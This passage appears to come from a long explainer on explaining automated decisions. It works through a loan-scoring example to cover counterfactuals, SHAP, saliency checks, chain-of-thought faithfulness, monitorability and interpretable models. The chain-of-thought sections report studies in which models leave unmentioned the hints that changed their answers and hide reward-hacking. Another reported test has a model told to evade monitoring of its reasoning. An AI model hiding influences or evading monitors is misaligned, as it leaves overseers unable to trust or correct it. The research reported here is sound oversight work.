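A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. For example, without the default, our applicant's score would have been 70 and the lender would have approved the loan. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed such statements to help people affected by automated decisions understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change to get a better one. They argued that none of these aims requires the person to understand the model's internal logic. The EU's Court of Justice has since accepted that such an explanation can be enough.

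With two yes-or-no features, the search is trivial. An applicant with insufficient income and a default, who scores 20, has to change both, because either change alone leads only to 40. With many features that vary continuously, Wachter and colleagues look for a new input $x'$ by solving

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\min}\;\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term measures how far the model's output $f_w(x')$ is from the desired output $y'$. The second measures how far $x'$ is from the actual input $x$. The program solves for $x'$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the output is close enough to $y'$.

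Everything now depends on what counts as a small change. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k\in F}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, a measure of how much it usually varies between people. A change of £1,000 in income then counts for little if incomes vary widely. The sum of absolute differences also tends to produce solutions that change only a few features, which people find easier to follow. The formula needs adjusting for features like D, though. If most people have no default, the median deviation is zero, and one can't divide by it.

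Their own experiments show how much the choice of distance matters. They trained a small network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for the changes that would lead to an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the search produced fractional values for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. When they restricted race to those two values, the result for one student was to raise a grade average of 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. Rescaling each feature by its spread gave a more sensible result for the same student, raising the grade average to 2.9 and the exam score from 18.3 to 34.1.

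The experiment also showed that a counterfactual can leave out an attribute that affects the network's output. The counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that race affected the output, but those for white students left race unchanged. A white student who saw only their own counterfactual might wrongly conclude that race played no part. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that doesn't change a protected attribute is no evidence that the attribute was irrelevant.

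A counterfactual can also be true but useless, for example if it concerns something the person cannot change. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend offering several. In our case, even one helps, because it points the applicant to the incorrect entry, which none of the three methods could detect by itself.

### One refusal, several correct answers

The results for the refused applicant look contradictory only if one forgets what each calculation compares.

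| Question about the score of 40 | Method | Income | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does it differ from the score of someone with insufficient income and no default? | Shapley values | +25 | −25 |
| How does it differ from the score of someone with sufficient income and no default? | Shapley values | 0 | −30 |
| How does it differ from the average score? | Shapley values | +11.25 | −13.75 |
| What does each feature contribute while the other stays as it is? | Linear surrogate on the two nearest neighbours | +20 | −30 |
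| What is the smallest change that leads to approval? | Counterfactual | leave as it is | remove it, for a score of 70 |

For an applicant who asks "why was I refused?", the natural comparison is with people who were approved. They all have sufficient income and no default. Compared with them, the applicant's default accounts for the whole gap. A comparison with someone else who was refused is arithmetically correct but doesn't help the applicant much.

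None of the rows contains the term −10ID. The surrogate 42.5 + 25I − 25D also lacks this term, yet its Shapley values against the reference I = 0, D = 0 are the same as those of the lender's formula. A person who sees only "+25, −25" can't tell which of the two models the lender uses. In this small case, an auditor could recover the full table of scores by querying all four kinds of applicant, but with many features there are too many combinations to query.

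### A postcode in place of the default

A model may also use a different feature from the one that people assume. Let P be 1 for applicants from one particular district and 0 for everyone else, and suppose that in every past record P happened to equal D. Everyone from the district had a default on file, and nobody else did. Then a model with the formula

score = 40 + 30I − 20P − 10IP

gives the same score as the lender's formula for every past applicant. An auditor who studies past decisions, however many, can't find out which of the two the lender has been using.

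A query outside the records can distinguish the two formulas. If our applicant lives in the district, the same application without the default scores 70 under the original formula but still 40 under the postcode formula. The statement "without the default you would have been approved" is therefore true only of the original formula, and the difference would matter to this applicant as soon as the lender deleted the stranger's entry.

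Whether SHAP detects the difference depends on how the software treats features outside the group $S$. One option is to fill them in from other people's records, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. If the four combinations of I and D are equally common in the records, the feature that the model uses gets −13.75 and the other gets 0, so the explanation identifies the right feature. But to calculate these values, the software has to query the model about applicants with a default and a postcode from outside the district, and the records contain no such people.

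The other option is to allow only combinations that occur in the data. The default and the postcode then get about −6.7 each for both models, although each model ignores one of the two features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in this second way, but they then assume the features are independent to make the calculation practical, which leads to the first version. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

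There are arguments for both. The model was trained and tested only on realistic combinations. If P always equals D in the training records, nothing in those records determines what the model does when P and D differ, so its output in that case may be an accident of training. But an applicant with a corrected file would still receive that output.

### Does the explanation depend on the model?

An explanation of a model should change if the model changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found that some popular methods for making saliency maps failed this basic requirement. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, displayed as a heat map of the important pixels. Most of the methods tested compute the map from gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, so they need access to the model's internals. But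 the tests apply to any attribution.

Adebayo and colleagues used two tests. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network to memorise the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. Plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM passed. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way through the network, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that draws the outlines in a picture without using a trained model. People had found these maps convincing partly because outlines look like objects.

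Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the failures were partly due to the choice of images. If a picture contains a single handwritten digit on an empty background, a random network and a trained one might both reasonably highlight the digit. They designed tasks in which the correct map was known and would differ from a random network's. In one, they put two pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed and highlighted the one that determined the label.

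Yona and Greenfeld dispute the verdict on one method, not the requirement that an explanation depend on the model. They add that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods they examined passed. That seems right. A method that fails on some images can still be useful, but a user looking at a single convincing map doesn't know whether it is one of the failures.

### What an attribution implies about a change

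People usually use an attribution to work out what would happen if something were different, such as whether a higher income would help or whether the model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP can't reliably answer such questions for a large class of models.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the average output for the reference. It is linear if, when a model merely adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution is what it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the reference to the input.

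Imagine a user who has to choose between two hypotheses about the model near an input, for instance that raising a feature raises the output, or that it lowers it. The user sees only the attribution. Call the rate of correct answers Spec when the first hypothesis is true and Sens when the second is true, in each case for the least favourable model. Then

$$\mathrm{Spec}\le 1-\mathrm{Sens}$$

A coin toss achieves the same, with 0.5 for each.

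The proof relies on the reference usually being some distance from the input. However the model behaves near the input, changing its behaviour further away, where the reference is, can give the feature any attribution. The same attribution is therefore compatible with a model whose output rises near the input and with one whose output falls there.

The theorem requires features with many possible values and a flexible class of models, such as neural networks, so it does not apply to the simple loan formula. But the formula still shows a mild form of the problem. Against the reference with sufficient income and no default, our applicant's income has an attribution of 0, even though losing that income would lower the applicant's score by 20 points.

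Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that attributions can also mislead outside the least favourable models. They analyse a very simple family of curves with one random parameter and find that the sign of the attribution is misleading at least a quarter of the time. They also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and computed attributions for 20 examples. They then used the attributions to predict which direction of change would raise the output and which features the network was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did on the images.

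The SHAP value of "+25" is still a correct average over two orders, but these results show that advice doesn't follow from it. To find out what a change would do, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the change and querying the model, many times if necessary. In their example, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect with over 90% reliability whether small changes in any of ten features affect a model's output, provided that the output can't change too steeply. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, so this isn't a general solution, but it does favour counterfactuals over attributions for an applicant who wants to know what to do next.

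Afroogh and colleagues object more broadly that a completely faithful surrogate would make the original model interpretable and leave nothing to explain. Any surrogate that people need must therefore be unfaithful, or at least of unknown faithfulness. Cynthia Rudin likewise argues against relying on post-hoc explanations for high-stakes decisions. The faithfulness objection is serious for anyone who presents a surrogate as the model's reasoning. It has less force against a claim about a few nearby inputs, since 50 + 20I − 30D is exactly right about three applicants without being the lender's formula. It doesn't apply to counterfactuals, because the model itself produces the score in "70 without the default".

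### When methods disagree

Data scientists often get conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists from US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. One recalled a refused loan for which one method showed that a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal, while another showed that it weighed against refusal.

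Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and four based on gradients, on four datasets. For a network trained on criminal-risk data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the top words. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when both used patches as features, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, but two of the gradient methods, which score single pixels, had almost no correlation with each other.

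*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) finds a similar pattern when it compares the overall feature rankings from SHAP and LIME for a credit-risk model with 17 features. The two methods share eight of their top ten features but order them quite differently. LIME's most important feature, whether the applicant owns a home, ranks eleventh under SHAP. A lender that has to give the main reasons for its refusals might therefore give different ones depending on which method it used.

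Sarpong and Commey defend the methods, arguing that a researcher who changes the reference is asking a different question, so the result should change too. They count a changed result as a failure only when the researcher doesn't state the reference or presents the result as the one true attribution. The loan example supports them, since several results in the table above disagree and none is wrong. Some of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured must be harmless in the same way, because a gradient and a Shapley value are different quantities.

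But this defence works only if users know which question each method answers. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, in 86% of responses the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know. They chose SHAP most often.

Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training, so that developers can decide how much disagreement to tolerate. This could help if it makes the model simpler around each input. But agreement alone is weak evidence that the explanations are right, because two methods can agree and both be misleading about how changing the input would affect the output.

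### What readers infer

People can draw false conclusions from a correct explanation. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, studied this with a model that scored applications for a higher credit limit. They first interviewed nine people without training in machine learning. All nine correctly identified from SHAP values which features had counted most. But four also believed they could tell from the SHAP values which way to change a feature. One reasoned that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be low and the applicant should increase them. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this kind of inference unreliable.

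Counterfactuals led seven of the nine to make the opposite mistake, assuming that the features in the smallest change must have been the most important for the original score. Showing several kinds of explanation side by side didn't reliably help, because people tended to stick with the one they liked and read the others as confirming it.

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online. Some questions could be answered from the explanation, and for the rest the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". People who saw only SHAP values with a short note got 67.6% of the answerable questions right, but only 28.7% of the "cannot tell" questions. A chatbot that pointed out what the explanation couldn't show raised accuracy on the "cannot tell" questions to 49.7%. Accuracy on these questions rose to 65.7% when the chatbot also supplied a different explanation that answered the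 person's question.

The participants with a chatbot also did better on the questions that had an answer, getting about 80% correct, so their improvement doesn't seem to come only from choosing "cannot tell" more often. But even in the best group, participants accepted about a third of the unsupported conclusions. A lender's explanation such as "default: −30" therefore needs a sentence next to it about what the number doesn't mean.

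### What these methods require of a system

Query access produces good explanations only if the model gives stable answers. If the lender updates the model halfway through a series of queries, the explanation will mix two models. The explanation method can also add instability. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies LIME's random sampling around the input as a source of uncertainty, so two runs on the same applicant can differ. Ribeiro and colleagues had expected LIME's weighting of the samples to make it fairly robust to this. Repeating the calculation and reporting the spread of results is an easy precaution.

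The features also have to mean something to the reader. An explanation in terms of income and defaults is readable because somebody designed the inputs that way, and such design choices affect the numbers. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept a classifier fixed and cut one continuous feature, age, into bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, but depending on the conditions, between 45% and 94% had a large change in their SHAP values without any change of class. The order of the features hardly changed, so this choice affects a lender that reports the top three factors less than one that reports points. When Patel repeated the calculations, LIME was between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP.

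Such explanations can also be manipulated, so an auditor should be able to run the queries independently of the lender.

Every attribution needs a stated reference point. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for researchers to report the assumptions behind an attribution along with the result. An applicant needs a much shorter version, such as "Compared with someone who has sufficient income and no default, the default on your file lowered your score by 30 points."

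## Can a language model explain itself?

The loan formula cannot explain its own scores, so a person has to explain them. Large language models, neural networks that learn to continue text, seem to remove this problem because anyone can ask one to explain its output and get a fluent answer.

Suppose the lender replaces its scoring program with a language model and gives it the scoring rules and each application. For our applicant, the model writes: "40 + 30 = 70 for income. 70 − 20 = 50 for the default. 50 − 10 = 40 because both apply. Refuse." Researchers call the steps a model writes on the way to an answer its chain of thought. Developers of "reasoning models" encourage long chains of thought through reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards high-scoring outputs.

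These lines may be the calculation itself, as they appear to be. They may also correctly summarize a calculation that took place elsewhere in the network, or they may have little to do with the refusal.

### An output that becomes an input

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it processes all the text so far, including what it has just written. "50 − 10 = 40" is therefore an output when the model writes it and an input when the model goes on to write "Refuse". If $x$ is the application with the lender's instructions, $c$ the chain of thought and $y$ the decision, then

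$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,c)$$

The model produces a chain $c$ with probability $p(c\mid x)$, then a decision whose probability may depend on both the application and the chain.

Decisions vary in how much they depend on the chain. Suppose someone deletes the last subtraction and lets the model continue from 50. If it writes "Approve", the written arithmetic was part of the mechanism, and the model was using the text as working memory, much as people do in long division. If it still writes "Refuse", it may have computed the score internally before it wrote the first line. The text would then be a report of that calculation, in this case a correct one.

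A chain of thought can also help produce a model's answer and still be a bad report of how the model reached it. For example, an applicant might have sufficient income and no default, but a file containing a note that a senior colleague would refuse the application. The note might lead the model to write two paragraphs about whether the income will last, which in turn lead it to refuse. All of these sentences contributed to the refusal, but none of them mentions the note that prompted them.

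### Reasons before and after the answer

If the applicant asks for reasons after the refusal, the model writes new text, which can't have influenced the earlier decision. MYCIN's HOW command looked up a stored record of the rules the program had used. A language model has no such record, apart from the text still in its context. It continues the conversation, taking the refusal as given. If a clerk pasted in "Approve" by mistake and asked for reasons, the model might well give reasons for approving.

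Such a justification may still be true. If the software has kept the earlier chain of thought, the justification may quote it, but its value as evidence then comes from the earlier text.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, classify chains of thought as post-hoc explanations, along with feature attributions and counterfactuals. The label fits a justification requested after the answer, but it fits reasoning written before the answer less well, because editing that reasoning can change the output, whereas editing a list of SHAP values changes nothing in the model.

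### Editing the reasoning

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut Claude models' chains of thought short, inserted mistakes into them and paraphrased them to test whether the models' answers would change, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. The effect of these edits on the answers varied substantially from task to task, so the same model can need its chain of thought for one answer but not for another.

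An unchanged answer is hard to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text, or it may have used the text by reading the inserted mistake and correcting it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) attributes a more general objection to Parcalabescu and Frank, that existing tests of this sort measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another and don't show how the model works inside. This seems right, although an answer that changes after an edit does show that the text had an effect.

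One way around the problem is to design the system so that the answer must depend on the text. Young describes Faithful CoT, a method by Lyu and colleagues in which the model translates a question into a program and ordinary software runs it. At the lender, the model would write the scoring formula as code with I = 1 and D = 1, and the computer would return 40. The code would show how the score was calculated, but the translation would remain unexplained, including why the model read the file as showing a default. Many questions also can't be translated into programs.

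### Planting a hint

Researchers can edit a model's reasoning to test whether the answer depends on it. Other tests check whether the reasoning mentions a factor that the experimenter knows affected the answer. Turpin and colleagues introduced this idea in 2023. They put biasing features into prompts and found that the models' answers shifted, but the reasoning didn't mention the features.

The best-known study of reasoning models is *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. They inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so lack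 of space doesn't explain the omissions.

Chen and colleagues also examined cases where a model exploited hints more often because reinforcement learning rewarded it for doing so. This use of hints was mentioned in the model's reasoning in fewer than 2% of cases. Training on results alone made the chains of thought somewhat more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off.

Young repeated the hint test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then once with each type of hint. All the hints pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer, and defined

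$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

Of 41,832 runs, 10,276 counted as influenced by one of the five text hints. The sixth hint only changed the order of the options. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters in use explained little of the variation.

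Young also tried a second way of judging. It accepted any chain with telltale words such as "professor" and "believes", and sent only the remainder to a panel of three other models. The results differ most where the hint was an expert's opinion:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
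| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword method counts any chain of thought that mentions the professor, even if it then argues on other grounds. Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the reasoning relied on the hint, so it could fail such a chain. The models' relative rankings change between the two methods, although Young maintains that they are stable. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from third to ninth. Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts also suggest that models mention social pressure less reliably than rule-breaking, but the keyword method gives the professor hint the highest rate.

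DeepSeek-R1 had a faithfulness rate of 39% in one study and 74.8% in the other. Young says the likely reasons are more explicit hints, a broader criterion for acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model between the studies. A faithfulness rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how the hints were worded and how acknowledgment was judged. Still, every model in both studies sometimes failed to mention a hint that had changed its answer.

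Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions, without artificial planted hints. One sign is a model that gives the same answer to two opposite questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. A model might, for instance, answer "yes" both to "Is applicant A a better risk than B?" and to "Is B a better risk than A?", with good arguments in each case. Something other than the arguments must then be producing the "yes". Reasoning models did better than others on such tests but were not entirely faithful.

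### How much models can do without writing

A chain of thought is most reliable as evidence on tasks the model can't solve without it. The range of such tasks shrank considerably during 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reported on tests of leading models, including how difficult a mathematics problem they could solve without writing down any working. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. These times estimate the problems' difficulty, and the model itself may need only seconds.

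In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured how well models perform without a chain of thought and how well they can control what their chain of thought contains. Performance without a chain of thought improves as the base model, the product of the initial training on large amounts of text, gets better at predicting text. Some changes in architecture also improve it. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the content. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, the degree to which an overseer can detect particular aspects of a model's conduct, such as whether it will cause harm. They still conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

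The link with prediction is awkward because developers are trying to make models predict text better. They can avoid a particular architecture, but they are unlikely to stop improving their base models.

In its announcement of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI concedes that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show how often it would do so unprompted. OpenAI adds that Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

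This is somewhat reassuring for people who monitor an agent through days of difficult work, but much less helpful to the loan applicant. A current model can easily add 30 and subtract 20 and 10 without writing anything down, and it can make many of the routine decisions that affect people the same way. In these cases, the chain of thought may be accurate, but the difficulty of the task is no longer a reason to believe it.

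### Useful evidence or a plausible story?

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and some forty other researchers defended written reasoning as evidence. They called monitoring it a "new and fragile opportunity" to catch misbehaviour, imperfect like every other method of oversight but worth using and protecting. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* goes further and states that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. On this view, a chain of thought can be useful without completely matching the internal computation, as long as it shows signs of misbehaviour often enough.

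How much an auditor can learn from a chain of thought that doesn't cite an influence depends on how often the model cites the influences that do affect it. Suppose a colleague's note sways 30 out of every 100 loan decisions, and the model never cites the note when it made no difference. If the model cites an influential note 70% of the time, close to Young's average, then 79 of the 100 chains don't cite the note, and it swayed 9 of those decisions. The chance that the note swayed a decision whose chain doesn't cite it is therefore about 11%. At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's citation rate of 25%, the chance is about 24%. At a rate of 2%, it is just under 30%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing, since the chance was 30% before reading the chain. In all three cases, a chain that does cite the note is strong evidence that the note swayed the decision.

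Moshkovitz and colleagues take the stricter position. They require any explanation presented as reflecting a model to be verifiably consistent with the model, or with the specific behaviour it describes. A detailed and sensible chain of thought doesn't necessarily meet this standard, and a reader can't verify it from the text alone. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about explanation methods in general, and almost a quarter either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it.

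The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different uses. An investigator who finds "the colleague wants a refusal, so I will look for a reason" in a chain of thought has a valuable lead and can follow it up by other means, such as rerunning the case without the note or examining the network's internal activity. An applicant who receives a chain of thought as *the* reason for a refusal needs it to meet the stricter standard, which current models don't. The applicant would learn more by resubmitting the application without the default and counting the approvals over several runs, because the model's answers may vary.

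### What a developer has to preserve and disclose

A model's written reasoning loses its value if training rewards it for looking good. A model rewarded for harmless-sounding chains of thought may learn to leave out the revealing parts without changing its behavior. Outsiders can't tell from the finished text whether this happened, so they depend on the developer to disclose it. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning, and concluded that the effect on monitorability was probably not substantial. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

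Training can also make chains of thought easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a stage of training that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage needs no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. It improved monitorability in all three models tested, whose reasoning researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. But a chain can predict a refusal perfectly and still omit the colleague's note, so a developer who uses this method would still need to run hint tests.

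Developers should also publish the results of such tests, together with the hints and the judging rule. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the datasets that OpenAI uses and the code for its main measure, so others can repeat the tests. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, wants every leading developer to publish how its models' ability to work without written reasoning changes as their base models improve. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers file their reporting on monitorability with the AI Office. These figures also matter for other safety claims. *Astra is hard to monitor* points out that OpenAI's evidence for Astra's good behaviour relies in important places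 on monitoring Astra's reasoning.

For an individual decision, the developer or lender has to keep the original chain of thought with the exact input, the answer and the model version. An auditor running editing tests also needs permission to insert altered reasoning and let the model continue from there, which ordinary query access may not include.

Users often see only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning, so they can miss what influenced the answer. In a rough keyword count from Young's study, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the influential hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this difference suppression, which is a strong word for answers that may simply not repeat the reasoning.

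A summary falls somewhere in between. It may misstate the chain of thought, which may itself misstate what determined the answer, so both need checking. But the full text can run to thousands of words. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at a large technology organisation who build systems out of several language models. One wanted developers to see the details and users to see higher-level summaries. Another wanted logs that would let both groups follow the exchanges between models step by step.

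The lender could reasonably send the applicant a short summary if it labels the summary as such, states who or what wrote it, and lets the applicant or a reviewer open the full text. If the lender deletes the full text after sending the letter, nobody can check the summary against it.

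## What does it take to show the mechanism inside a model?

A function pairs inputs with outputs, and a mechanism is the steps that produce each output from its input. The lender could score applicants with the formula 40 + 30I − 20D − 10ID, or it could store the four scores in a table and look up the right row. Every applicant gets the same score either way, so an outsider who can only submit applications cannot tell which method the lender uses.

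The formula and the table differ in how easily the lender can change them. To treat defaults more leniently, the lender can change −20 to −10 in the formula. This raises our applicant's score from 40 to 50, which is now enough for approval, and the score of people with insufficient income and a default from 20 to 30. The same change takes two edits in the table, and an employee who makes only one of them accidentally creates a different policy. If the lender starts asking about guarantors, the formula needs one new term, while the table grows to eight rows that somebody has to fill in. If the lender lets I take the value 0.5 for people whose income is nearly sufficient, the original formula gives such a person 30 points with a default on file, but the table has no row for them.

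A third program would produce the same scores by counting the points in an applicant's favour (sufficient income, no default) and converting a count of 0, 1 or 2 into 20, 40 or 70. Raising the middle value from 40 to 50 would approve our applicant, but it would also approve everyone with insufficient income and no default. Predicting what a repair will do therefore requires knowing the program's steps. A developer can choose a model whose steps people can read, or researchers can try to work out the steps of an existing network.

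### Models that people can read

A common type of interpretable model is the additive model with pairwise terms:

$$\text{score}(x)=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{j<k}f_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

The lender's formula is a small example, with $\beta_0 = 40$, single-feature terms 30I and −20D, and a pairwise term of −10ID. In larger models, each $f_j$ is a curve that the training algorithm fits to the data, and an analyst can plot each curve separately.

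In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues trained a model of this type to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Since asthma had its own term in the model, physicians could see the problem and remove the term. A neural network trained on the same records could easily learn the same pattern without storing it in any single place where a physician could find it.

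Cynthia Rudin made the general case for readable models in 2019 in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. One of her examples is a rule list that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool with well over a hundred possible inputs. The list treats young men differently from young women, which may be unfair, but a defendant can see that and object.

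Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of people is wrong about the other 10%, and that an organisation relying on one has to check two models instead of one. Rudin adds that complicated, secret scores hide typing errors in the input. At the lender, a published scorecard with a line for defaults would lead our applicant to the stranger's debt, but so would a counterfactual explanation. Readable models therefore have less of an advantage in exposing input errors than Rudin suggests.

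Many quite different models usually fit the same data about equally well, and Rudin's boldest argument is that such a large set is likely to include an interpretable one. That is a good reason to look for one, but it doesn't guarantee success on any particular dataset, and Rudin acknowledges that the search can be computationally hard. Rudin proposes that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

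### Does readability cost accuracy?

The evidence from lending is unusually direct. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to explain black-box models trained on applications for home-equity credit. Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead, and reported that its accuracy was within one percentage point of the best black box the team could build. In a broader 2025 study, Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model and seven other common kinds of model on 20 tabular datasets, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

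One percentage point could matter to a lender, since over 500,000 applications it amounts to 5,000 decisions. But the gap measured on past data is uncertain, and an error like the one about asthma can lower accuracy by more than a point once the model is in use. When the data has only a dozen meaningful columns, it seems fair to expect whoever prefers the black box to show how much accuracy it adds.

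This doesn't extend to language models. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, accept that there is no known way to make a large language model interpretable by design. Researchers have trained small language models with most of their weights held at zero, which makes the remaining connections easier to follow, but these models lose capacity. Anyone studying the mechanism of a leading model therefore has to start from the trained network.

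### Finding features in a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network. Afroogh and colleagues describe its aim as identifying how neurons, layers and other components together implement algorithms. They warn that the resulting account may itself be complex.

Many neurons are hard to interpret individually because they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. For example, two neurons could record three facts about an applicant by representing a default as (1, 0), sufficient income as (−0.5, 0.87) and a city address as (−0.5, −0.87), which are three directions at equal angles. Each direction has a clear meaning, but the first neuron reacts to all three facts, so its value is hard to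 interpret without the second. This method works only when few of the facts hold at once, because if all three do, the values add up to zero, as if none of the facts had been recorded.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find such directions. It takes an activation $x$ (a list of intermediate values from the original network), turns it into a much longer list $h$, and tries to rebuild $x$ from that:

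$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat{x}=W_d h+b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b_e$ and $b_d$ to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i h_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity in $h$, so that most entries are zero for any given text. Each entry of $h$ is called a feature, and researchers name it by reading the texts on which it is most active, for example passages about unpaid debts. They also choose $\lambda$ and the length of $h$, so the list of features depends on their choices as well as on the network. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer active features to read but makes the reconstruction worse.

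### Changing a value to test a cause

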